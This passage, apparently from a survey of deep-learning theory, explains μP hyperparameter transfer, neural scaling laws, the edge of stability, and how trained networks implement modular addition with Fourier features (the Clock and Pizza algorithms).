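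The same procedure applies to all architectures that fit, but its results depend on the architecture. Yang gives separate algorithms for the kernels of a recurrent network, a transformer and a network with batch normalization (which rescales each unit's activity across a batch of examples), and different kernels mean different inductive biases. The appropriate settings can also depend on the architecture. An attention head scores a query against a key by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the d products. If the vectors are unrelated, the products mostly cancel and add up to about √d, so engineers usually divide the score by √d. During training, queries and keys become correlated, and the sum grows like d. Under μP, a transformer therefore divides by d, a rule that a fully connected network doesn't need because it has no queries or keys.

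Critics of learning mechanics asked for a theory that treats the architecture as a variable and derives how designs differ. Tensor Programs do this, though mostly for quantities such as the size of an update. The feature-learning limits also determine the trained function in principle, but their equations are much harder to solve than those of the lazy regime.

### Tuning a large model on a small one

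The best learning rate for a narrow network is often wrong for a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and found that, with standard settings, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. Under μP, it stayed nearly the same. An engineer can therefore try many settings on a small model and copy the best ones to a large one, a method called *hyperparameter transfer*. On the Imbue podcast, Jamie Simon compared this to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if the builders know how the strength of their materials changes with size.

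The largest tests used two early language models. For BERT-large, which has 350 million weights, Yang, Hu and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million weights. The search used about as much computation as training BERT-large once, and BERT-large did better with the settings it found than with the published, carefully tuned ones. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training diverged.

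For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, the team tuned a model with 40 million, using 7% of the compute needed to train the large one. With the transferred settings, the large model beat the published model of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large. This comparison is less clean than the one for BERT. The team also retrained GPT-3 with its original settings as a check, but mistakenly gave it a different type of attention, and the model with the transferred settings used more precise arithmetic. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these differences rather than the transferred settings.

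The method also has limits that the theory helps to explain. The right amount of regularization, such as dropout or weight decay, depends on the amount of data as well as the model, so one can't simply copy it from a small model. *Tensor Programs V* gives experiments but no proof for transfer between models of different depths, batch sizes and training times. The best spread of the starting weights, for example, did not transfer well across depth.

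### Depth, experts and ordinary widths

Later work extended the theory to networks with many layers. Each layer of a transformer adds a contribution to a running vector. The sum of L contributions grows roughly as √L if they are unrelated and as L if they point the same way, so there are again two natural ways to scale them. If each contribution is divided by L, the vector changes smoothly from layer to layer as L goes to infinity. If each is divided by √L, the vector follows a random path. According to Simon and colleagues, Dey and others found in 2025 that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two rules. Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which limit matters more.

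Engineers can also scale a mixture-of-experts model by adding experts, enlarging each one or changing the share that is active for each token, so a rule for width alone is not enough. Malaśnicki and others studied such scaling in 2025, and Jiang and others did so in 2026. Simon and colleagues still list extending hyperparameter transfer to further dimensions as an open problem.

A more basic problem is why transfer works at all in models of ordinary size. The theorems describe what happens as width goes to infinity with a fixed number of training steps, whereas engineers train models of finite width on enormous datasets and use more data for larger models. *Tensor Programs V* also points out that the small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, but not so wide that it computes nearly the same function, because then nobody would need the large model.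 Transfer is useful only because the best settings converge much faster than the function does as width grows, and the theory of the limit doesn't explain why.

Three groups have since made some progress on this. According to Simon and colleagues, work by Noci and others in 2024, and by Ghosh and others and Hayou in 2025, suggests that the best settings depend approximately on a few statistics of the network's matrices. Under μP, these statistics stop changing at fairly modest widths, long before the network's outputs do. This explanation relies on measured regularities and doesn't show why those statistics settle so early.

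### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists use these limits because they regard a real network as an approximation of an infinite one. Weather forecasters similarly approximate the atmosphere with a grid, and a finer grid gives a smaller error but takes more computation. Simon and colleagues call this belief about networks the *Discretization Hypothesis*. It holds that a network's limited size generally makes it perform worse, and that the only benefit is saving data, time, memory and computation. They acknowledge that nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it, but write that little in the mathematical study of large models makes sense without it.

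*Tensor Programs V* offers some support. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 under μP, using the same settings for all of them. Except for a brief period early on, wider models matched or outperformed narrower ones throughout training, though the team had the resources for only one run at each width. With standard settings and a large learning rate, wider transformers sometimes did worse. Someone who saw only those runs might have wrongly credited small networks with an inherent advantage, because the scaling caused the difference.

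The lazy limit, in which features stay fixed, raises the same issue. Ordinary networks often outperform their own neural tangent kernels, so their finite size appears to help them. But in Yang and Hu's experiments, infinite-width networks that learn features outperform finite ones. The hypothesis is therefore plausible only if theorists choose the right limit, and they haven't yet found it for depth.

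Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be falsified by evidence that limited size brings a general benefit that cannot be achieved in any other way. Such evidence would be hard to establish. If a narrow network generalized better than a wide one from a small dataset, a defender could reply that the wide network would do as well with more weight decay or a shorter training run, and a critic would have to rule out every such remedy. In practice, the hypothesis is more likely to lose support gradually, if theorists keep having to add corrections for finite size to predict what real networks do.

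### Simpler derivations and missing algorithms

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) derives the μP rules with less theory, using elementary linear algebra. If the activities in a layer of n units have size about 1, the vector of activities has length about √n. A matrix that leads from 1,000 units to 4,000 must therefore stretch a vector of length about 32 to a length of about 63, which is a factor of about 2. In general, the factor is √(units out / units in). For the activities to change by about 1 in a training step, the change in the matrix must stretch its input by a similar factor. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Because a gradient step on one example lines up with that example's activities, controlling the spectral norms of the matrix and its update is enough to control the size of the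 activities and of their changes.

Yang was one of the three, and they describe the original derivation of μP as fairly involved. The objection is therefore fair for the practical rule. But the simple argument is also theory, and it covers less. It shows that one set of scalings keeps updates at the right size. The longer proofs show what the network converges to under those scalings and, for fully connected networks, that the only alternative is the lazy regime. Yang and colleagues prove their condition mainly for fully connected networks, and extending it to any architecture still depends on Tensor Programs.

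The more serious objection is that none of this helps to find out what a trained model computes. In the lazy regime, the trained function has a complete formula, a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The formula contains no learned features or circuits because lazy networks don't develop any.

In the rich regime, a limit could in principle contain an algorithm. Suppose that half the units of a very wide network compute h₁ from the XOR network, with an output weight of 2, and the other half compute h₂, with an output weight of −4. With 1/N scaling, the output is h₁ − 2h₂, which is the counting solution. The distribution of units has two clusters, and a reader could work out the algorithm by examining them. A distribution with several clusters also partly meets Lillicrap and Kording's objection to the comparison with a gas, since units need to be interchangeable only within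 a cluster.

To find the clusters without training a network, however, theorists have to solve the equations of the limit for the specific data. They have done this for two-layer networks on tasks with a simple known structure, but not for a deep transformer trained on text. Engineers can use μP without solving these equations because its rules for width don't depend on the data. For the same reason, the rules can't be used to distinguish a model that has learned to add from one that has memorized a table of sums.

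## Scaling laws and the curvature limit in training

The theory of wide networks derives predictions from the equations of training. Researchers found two other regularities by measurement before theorists tried to explain them. A model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model and its dataset grow, and the curvature of the loss rises during training until it reaches a definite limit. Theorists have so far had more success explaining the second.

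### A power law for the loss

A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, leaving out of the count the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors. With enough data, the loss followed

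L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Ten times as many weights multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. Halving it takes about 9,000 times as many. When data are the bottleneck, a similar law holds for the number of training tokens D, with an exponent of 0.095. Kaplan and colleagues combined the two in one formula:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D ]^α_D

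When the amount of data, D, is very large, the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to the law for the number of weights, N. For any fixed D, adding weights eventually stops helping. According to the fit, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from limited data.

In these formulas the loss can fall to zero, which is impossible for real text because nobody can predict every next word. Later fits, such as the one for DeepMind's Chinchilla models in 2022, therefore add a constant E for the unavoidable loss:

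L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the Chinchilla data and got E ≈ 1.82, α ≈ 0.35 and β ≈ 0.37. With these values and unlimited data, going from one billion to ten billion weights removes 55% of the avoidable loss but lowers the total loss by only 9%, from 2.17 to 1.98. Fitting a power law without E to these two totals gives an exponent of 0.04. The exponents 0.076 and 0.35 therefore needn't contradict each other, and comparing exponents from two studies means little unless both treat E the same way.

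The exponents are also less exact than the formula suggests. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model size, β ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The error of the fit was about six times smaller, partly because separate curves have more adjustable numbers. The exponents also depend on how weights are counted. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of available computation, while the Chinchilla team concluded that it grows roughly as the square root. Using the same two-layer transformers, Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the first result by leaving the embedding tables out of the count and the second by including them.

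### What changes with the architecture

Before transformers became standard, Hestness, Narang and colleagues compared several architectures in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained each on increasingly large shares of a dataset, looked for the best model size for each share, and measured how the error fell. Most of their networks were recurrent, meaning they carry a memory from one step of a sequence to the next. In an LSTM, learned gates control what the memory keeps, while a recurrent highway network passes the memory through several layers at every step.

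| Task | Networks compared | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | LSTMs with two and four layers; recurrent highway networks | 0.066 for all |
| Recognizing speech | A network of convolutional and LSTM layers; a network with attention and LSTM layers | 0.299 for both |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent highway networks, trained with plain gradient descent or with Adam | 0.094 and 0.095 |

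Doubling the data therefore cut the loss by about 4% in word prediction and the error by about 19% in speech recognition, whichever architecture Hestness and colleagues used. The architecture affected the constant that multiplies the power law. Four-layer LSTMs, for example, were about 1.5% less accurate than two-layer ones but improved at the same rate. Earlier theories had mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1 for every task, and the team could not explain the much smaller values it found. The exponent also depends on how one scores the answers. For image classifiers, it was 0.31 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.49 when any of its first five did.

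This agreement between architectures holds when loss is plotted against the amount of data. The size of the best two-layer LSTM grew as the 0.69 power of dataset size, and that of the best four-layer LSTM grew as the 0.78 power. Dividing the loss exponent for data by each of these gives a loss exponent for model size of 0.095 for two layers and 0.084 for four, so the deeper network gained less from extra weights. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also reports a lower scaling exponent for a two-layer LSTM than for a one-layer one, and the two-layer network did worse at every scale.

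Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as the transformers did but fell behind on later ones, where a transformer can still look up any earlier token. Changes within the transformer mattered much less. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

The power-law form held for every architecture in these experiments, and the exponent for data held across some quite different recurrent networks, but the constants did not carry over. Kaplan and colleagues point out that N_c and D_c change even with how one tokenizes text, so their values have no fundamental meaning.

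### Predicting the exponent from the text

Since the exponent varied much more with the task than with the architecture, many theorists looked for its origin in the data. Suppose that the k-th most common fact in a body of text appears with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5, and that a model with room for n facts learns the n most common. The facts it lacks then have a total frequency proportional to 1/√n, so a model with four times the room makes half as many errors. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a fuller model in which power laws in the data also produce power laws in the loss. In their model, the loss stops improving where the data's power law ends.

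Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted actual exponents for real collections of text. To make use of a token that stands n places back, a model has to detect its statistical connection with the next token. This connection weakens with distance as n^(−β), where β is now a property of the text. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent connections of size 1/√P. A real connection stands out only if n^(−β) is larger than that, so the model can use tokens up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). More context also makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty left after n tokens approaches its floor as n^(−γ). Inserting the longest usable distance for n gives

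loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The measured values for TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by language models, were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predict an exponent of 0.185. With that exponent, ten times as much data should extend the usable distance by a factor of 3.7 and remove about 35% of the excess loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The exponents for GPT-2-style transformers trained from scratch on each collection matched these predictions within the margins of error.

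One step in this test looks circular because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Counting pairs of tokens gives β, but there are far too many possible sequences of twenty tokens to find γ by counting. If γ depended on the model, the theory would be predicting one property of a network from another. They therefore repeated the estimate with other transformers, with Mamba and with a program that looks up matching passages, and all of them approached the same curve. This supports treating γ as a property of the text, but it doesn't show how the loss of a state-space model such as Mamba falls with more data.

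The theory depends on the architecture through one assumption, that a network quickly learns to use everything within the usable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for kernel methods, including lazy networks. They suggest that state-space models, and perhaps convolutional networks, share the transformer's exponents and differ only in the constants, but leave this open. In one artificial task with a nested structure, convolutional networks learned faster than the theory allows. The experiments on real text covered usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current models read hundreds of thousands.

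### Power laws without power laws in the data

If the power law in the loss came from a power law in the data, it should disappear when the data have none. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this by training two-layer transformers to predict the next position in random walks on a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one. The power law's squared error was about 7 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve when the team varied the model size, and 24 times smaller when they varied the amount of data.

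They also trained transformers on increasingly realistic imitations of English. As the text went from random chains of word pairs to the output of a small language model, the exponent for model size fell from about 0.98 to 0.50, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The data therefore affect how steep the scaling law is, even if they aren't needed to produce one.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trace a power law to the last step of a language model. This step, the *softmax*, turns a score yᵢ for each possible token into a probability proportional to e^(yᵢ). In real text, one continuation is often far more likely than all the others, and a model can match such a lopsided distribution only if its scores are far apart. Let b measure how far apart they are. Once b is large, though still much smaller than it should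 be, the remaining loss is about c/b for some constant c. The slope of the loss is then −c/b², and gradient descent gives

db/dt ∝ 1/b²

so b³ grows in proportion to the training time t. Hence b grows as t^(1/3), and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). Halving the remaining loss takes eight times as much training. The constant c can depend on the data, but the exponent can't.

Liu and colleagues derived this for a single-layer network that learns to imitate another of the same kind. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, found similar behaviour in Pythia, a family of openly available transformers. They let the exponent vary freely for four models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Mamba models and hybrids usually end in a softmax too, so the derivation should apply to them. The exponent would then be the same across these architectures because they share the last step.

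Liu and Gore add two terms, for the width m and the number of layers ℓ:

L = c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

The second term reflects interference between features, which occurs because networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The third is based on the assumption that layers reduce errors independently, much as averaging several measurements does. The exponents are supposed to be the same across a wide range of architectures and data, while the coefficients vary. For the Chinchilla models, the fitted coefficients imply that the ideal width is about 64 times the number of layers, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the avoidable loss by less than 5%. This would explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape matters little. Liu and Gore also predict that replacing ordinary layers with a mixture of experts changes the coefficients, especially c₃, but not the exponents if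 the mechanisms stay the same. They give no measurements of such models, and their evidence for the width and depth terms comes from a few families of ordinary transformers.

An exponent of one third for all text conflicts with Cagnetta and colleagues' predictions of 0.185 for stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia. Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and the exponent depends on the text. Later the predictions become concentrated, and the softmax determines the exponent. One could test this by training the same model on two bodies of text with different statistics. The exponents should differ at first and then become equal.

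### The part played by the optimizer

Scaling exponents can also depend on the training method. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied regression on fixed random features, a standard simplified model of scaling. On data with a spectrum like that of natural language, the exponent for model size was 0.12 under gradient descent and 0.31 under the natural gradient, a method that adapts each step to the local geometry of the problem. Doubling the model size would therefore reduce the loss by 8% under gradient descent and 19% under the natural gradient. Ramani and Jain leave open whether this holds for large language models, and cite signs that the advantage shrinks with size.

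*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) separates progress per step from progress per example. With plain gradient descent on batches, the loss follows the one-third law in training time, while no single exponent describes the curves for Adam. But the best loss attainable from a given amount of data follows the one-third law for both. This fits an earlier finding by Hestness and colleagues that, in character prediction, the two methods had nearly equal exponents and Adam's loss was about 5% lower.

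The exponent may depend even on how the starting weights and learning rates are scaled. Barkeshli and colleagues measured an exponent for model size of about 0.35 with standard settings and 0.5 with the maximal update parameterization. They call this result preliminary. The two sets of runs also differed in batch size and text length, so the cause is uncertain. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the exponent can depend on whether the network learns features and on data preparation. Simon and colleagues conclude that no existing theory reliably predicts the exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they count Cagnetta and colleagues' work as progress.

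### The edge of stability

The second regularity concerns the shape of the loss around the current weights. Gradient descent moves in steps, and a step can overshoot. Take a loss with a single weight, L = ½λw², where the curvature λ measures how fast the slope changes. The gradient is λw, so a step leads to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ) w

Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so a positive λ must be smaller than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. If the curvature is 190, the factor is −0.9, so the weight changes sign at every step but shrinks toward zero. If the curvature is 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

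The loss of a network with many weights has different curvatures in different directions, and the *sharpness* is the largest of them (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). Simon and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Jeremy Cohen and others trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 images with various learning rates η. They used *full-batch* training, which computes each step from the whole training set. For all three architectures, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above it. Theorists call the rise *progressive sharpening* and the plateau the *edge of stability*.

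It is easy to see why the limit is the same for every architecture, since its derivation uses nothing but the local shape of the loss. The surprise is that training stays so close to the limit without blowing up. A loss with two weights shows how this can happen:

L = ½yx²

Here y is a weight and also the curvature in the x direction. One step of gradient descent replaces x by (1 − ηy)x and y by y − ½ηx². Suppose η is 0.01, x starts at 1, and y starts at 210, slightly above the limit of 200. At first x flips sign at every step and grows in size by about 10%. Since x² is positive whatever the sign of x, every step lowers y. After about 35 steps, the size of x reaches nearly 15 and y drops below 200. The swings in x then die away, and y ends up near 189. In a network, progressive sharpening would push the curvature up again, and the cycle would repeat.

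According to Simon and colleagues, Alex Damian and others worked out this *self-stabilization* for more general losses in 2022. The effect comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which determine how the curvature in one direction changes as the weights move in another. In 2025, Cohen and others showed how to predict the path of training without following every swing. The path consists of a smooth average and oscillations around it, and the average moves as if the loss contained a penalty on curvature. In the example with two weights, x averages roughly zero but x² doesn't, so a steady downward pull on y remains. If the rest of training raised y by 1 each step, swings of about 14 would cancel the rise, because ½ × 0.01 × 14² is about 1. For several optimizers, the predicted average closely matched the training of realistic networks.

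These results hold for full-batch training, but engineers train large models on batches. The random differences between batches also push the weights towards lower curvature, and this effect is stronger with smaller batches, so the sharpness may not settle at 2/η.

The initial rise in sharpness is also unexplained in realistic networks, at least quantitatively. Mathematicians have proved that it occurs in deep linear networks, and the smallest of these, which multiplies its input by w₁w₂, may show one reason. If its two weights start equal and near zero, both end at 2 when the network learns to multiply by 4. The sharpness falls from about 4 to 2 in the first half of learning, then climbs to 8 because the output becomes more sensitive to each weight as the other grows. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether progressive sharpening in ordinary networks comes from the architecture,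 the data or both.

### What the laws reveal about one model

The same small network shows that sharpness reveals little about what a model computes. The weights 2 and 2 multiply the input by 4, and so do the weights 8 and ½. At a solution, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is 8 for the first pair and 64.25 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, so training cannot settle on the second pair. The learning rate thus affects which weights training finds, even among weights that compute the same function. Conversely, a network with weights 2 and −2, trained on data that require multiplying by −4, also has a sharpness of 8 but computes a different function.

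A scaling law is more informative about a single model, because it predicts how well that model should perform. When large models fell short of the curve, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of badly chosen settings, and increasing the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. But a model exactly on the curve may still work in many different ways, just as the two XOR networks reach the same loss by different methods.

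A language model can gain an entire ability with almost no change in its loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10% to nearly 100%. Its average loss falls by about 0.000023. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random start, which is almost 900 times as much.

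## Modular addition in fully connected networks and transformers

It is hard to tell from a network's loss how it adds, so researchers have analyzed small networks that only add. In the usual task, *modular addition*, a network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, since three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Researchers have worked out in detail how some trained networks do this and have looked for the same algorithm in other architectures.

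### Adding with waves

A network gives each possible answer c a score and chooses the answer with the highest one. Suppose the score is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where k, a whole number from 1 to p − 1, is the *frequency* of the wave. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p. If p is prime, this happens only for the right answer. With p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and k = 1, the sum is 7, the remainder is 2, and the scores are:

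| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

When p is large, a single wave scores the right answer only slightly higher than the best wrong one, because a cosine is nearly flat around its peak. For p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. Adding waves of several frequencies widens the gap, since they all peak at the right answer but are rarely all high at the same wrong answer. With the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

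To compute these scores, a network can place each number on a circle. With w short for 2πk/p, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b becomes (cos wb, sin wb). Then

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc

Finding the cosine and sine of w(a + b) requires multiplying a term that depends on a by one that depends on b, which a purely linear layer can't do. Computing the score from these values is then easy, because cos wc and sin wc are constants that can serve as weights. Researchers call such cosine and sine waves *Fourier features*, after the method of writing a pattern as a sum of waves.

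### Taking a transformer apart

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. The network soon memorized the training pairs but did badly on the others. It became almost perfect on new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed generalization that researchers call *grokking*.

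Nanda and colleagues split the network's weights and activity into waves. The vectors representing the numbers had significant components at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those six, the ones in the example above. For 433 of the 512 MLP units, a formula built from waves of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity. A weighted sum of the five score formulas accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

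They then altered the network to test the explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Replacing the activity of the 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. The connections from the MLP to the scores used ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Without the activity in those ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability.

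The explanation also clarified how grokking happens. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the wave circuit was forming even though performance on new pairs hardly changed. Performance then improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when this would happen.

Unlike the hand-built XOR network, this one was trained by gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues still explained it without a theory of why training should produce waves, though they needed Fourier analysis.

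### The Clock and the Pizza

The explanation didn't fully carry over to a slightly different transformer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers with p = 59 and gave some of them constant attention, which can only add the information from both positions, regardless of its content. Ordinary attention can also multiply, because how much it takes from each position depends on the content. The researchers concluded that their network with ordinary attention used the algorithm described above, which they named the *Clock*, and that the one with constant attention used another, the *Pizza*.

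A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite, so the network still has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU units are enough for an absolute value, as in the XOR network that takes the difference between its inputs. The resulting score is approximately

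|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For p = 5 and k = 1, the right answer to 3 + 4 now scores 0.81 instead of 1, and the right answer to 1 + 3 scores 0.31. If two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and every answer scores close to zero. Using several circles compensates for this, because different pairs are opposite on each one. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

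Zhong and colleagues also mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. A transformer with 1,024 numbers per vector learned the Pizza even with fully ordinary attention, though only after several tries. The type of attention therefore made one algorithm more likely but didn't determine which one a network learned.

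Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later study.

### Weak and strong universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguished two versions of the idea that different networks learn the same thing. Under *strong universality*, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under *weak universality*, they share underlying principles, but each implements them with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features and circuits.

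They tested both on a larger family of tasks. A *group* is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Modular addition is also a group, because turning a wheel by a steps and then by b steps is the same as turning it by a + b. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks turn each operation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. For modular addition, these are rotation matrices, one set for each frequency. Other groups have their own basic sets of matrices, which mathematicians call *irreducible representations*. (They have nothing to do with representations in the sense of a network's internal activity.)

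Chughtai and colleagues trained fully connected networks and transformers on seven groups. The networks all appeared to use the matrix algorithm, which supports weak universality. But which sets of matrices a network used, and how many, varied with its random initialization, even when the architecture and data were the same. Transformers also learned fewer sets than fully connected networks, although they had more weights. Chughtai and colleagues took these differences as evidence against strong universality.

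Even the weak version was challenged. According to later work by McCracken and others, Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found a different algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues had tested their own explanation extensively. In their main network for reordering five objects, two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores, and keeping only that part of the scores lowered the loss by 70%. An explanation can evidently pass such tests and still have a serious competitor, as Méloux and colleagues found for XOR.

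### One algorithm or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions of fully connected networks all carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. They derive it from the *Chinese remainder theorem*. For example, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves the remainder 3 when divided by 7 must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves the remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both series, so the two remainders identify it. Mathematicians call each of these evenly spaced sets a *coset*.

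When p is 59 or 113, this can work only approximately, because both numbers are prime and have no smaller factor except 1. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an *approximate coset*, a set of numbers that lie close together when all the numbers are arranged around a circle according to a frequency. A unit with that frequency is active only for numbers in such a set. Units with different frequencies together narrow the answer to the number their sets share.

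If this description is right, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, when p = 113, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for the right answer to lead by more than 0.1 per frequency at least half the time. When p is ten times as large, six are enough. In trained networks of all three kinds, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. When p = 66, which is not prime, the networks also preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets.

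Fully connected networks with a single hidden layer and fixed inputs don't fit as well, because they learn nearly all the available frequencies, of which there are 29 when p = 59. Networks that have another layer or learn their own vectors for the numbers use only a handful. McCracken and colleagues were the first to show that these two changes reduce the number of frequencies, but they don't know why.

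Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the networks thought to use the Clock, the inputs to the first layer of MLP units formed the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza. The multiplication must then happen mainly in the ReLU units, and attention must contribute little. A fully connected network that received the two vectors side by side, instead of their sum, formed a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, on which both numbers keep their own position. One way of flattening the torus gives the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all four designs as variants of one solution.

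Zhong and colleagues had tested whether the scores respond in the same way to small changes in either number, as they do in a Pizza but not in a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the same measure and still found a very strong difference between networks with constant and ordinary attention. Some units in the networks with ordinary attention also contained waves in a + b, as one would expect in a Clock. There is good evidence that the two types of network begin the calculation in much the same way, but not that they are identical.

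Whether the explanation survives a change of architecture therefore depends on how much detail it includes:

| Part of the explanation | What happens when the network changes |
|---|---|
| Waves give the right answer the highest score | Holds in many fully connected networks and transformers |
| The network multiplies, or averages and takes absolute values | Varies with attention and width, though researchers disagree about how much |
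| The number of frequencies | Varies with depth, trainable vectors and the size of p |
| The particular frequencies | Vary with the random start |

The abstract description covers more networks because it omits steps, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza. With one circle left, the Pizza network failed on pairs a certain distance apart, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. Someone who only wants to know what to look for in a new network may need only the waves.

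### Deriving the waves from training

These studies describe what networks learned but do not explain why training leads to waves. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, took a step toward an explanation by writing down suitable weights for a fully connected network with one hidden layer, whose units square their input instead of applying ReLU. In a solution of this kind, each unit has a frequency and two random shifts, φ and ψ, and computes

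(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))²

Multiplying this out produces several waves, including cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ). The unit's weight for the answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). Averaging over many units cancels all the other waves and leaves ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), the score from the wave algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that such weights also work with ReLU, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. Gromov's trained networks came close to his formula, and in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) found similar agreement for multiplication and for sums of many terms. But the formula doesn't explain why gradient descent finds these weights.

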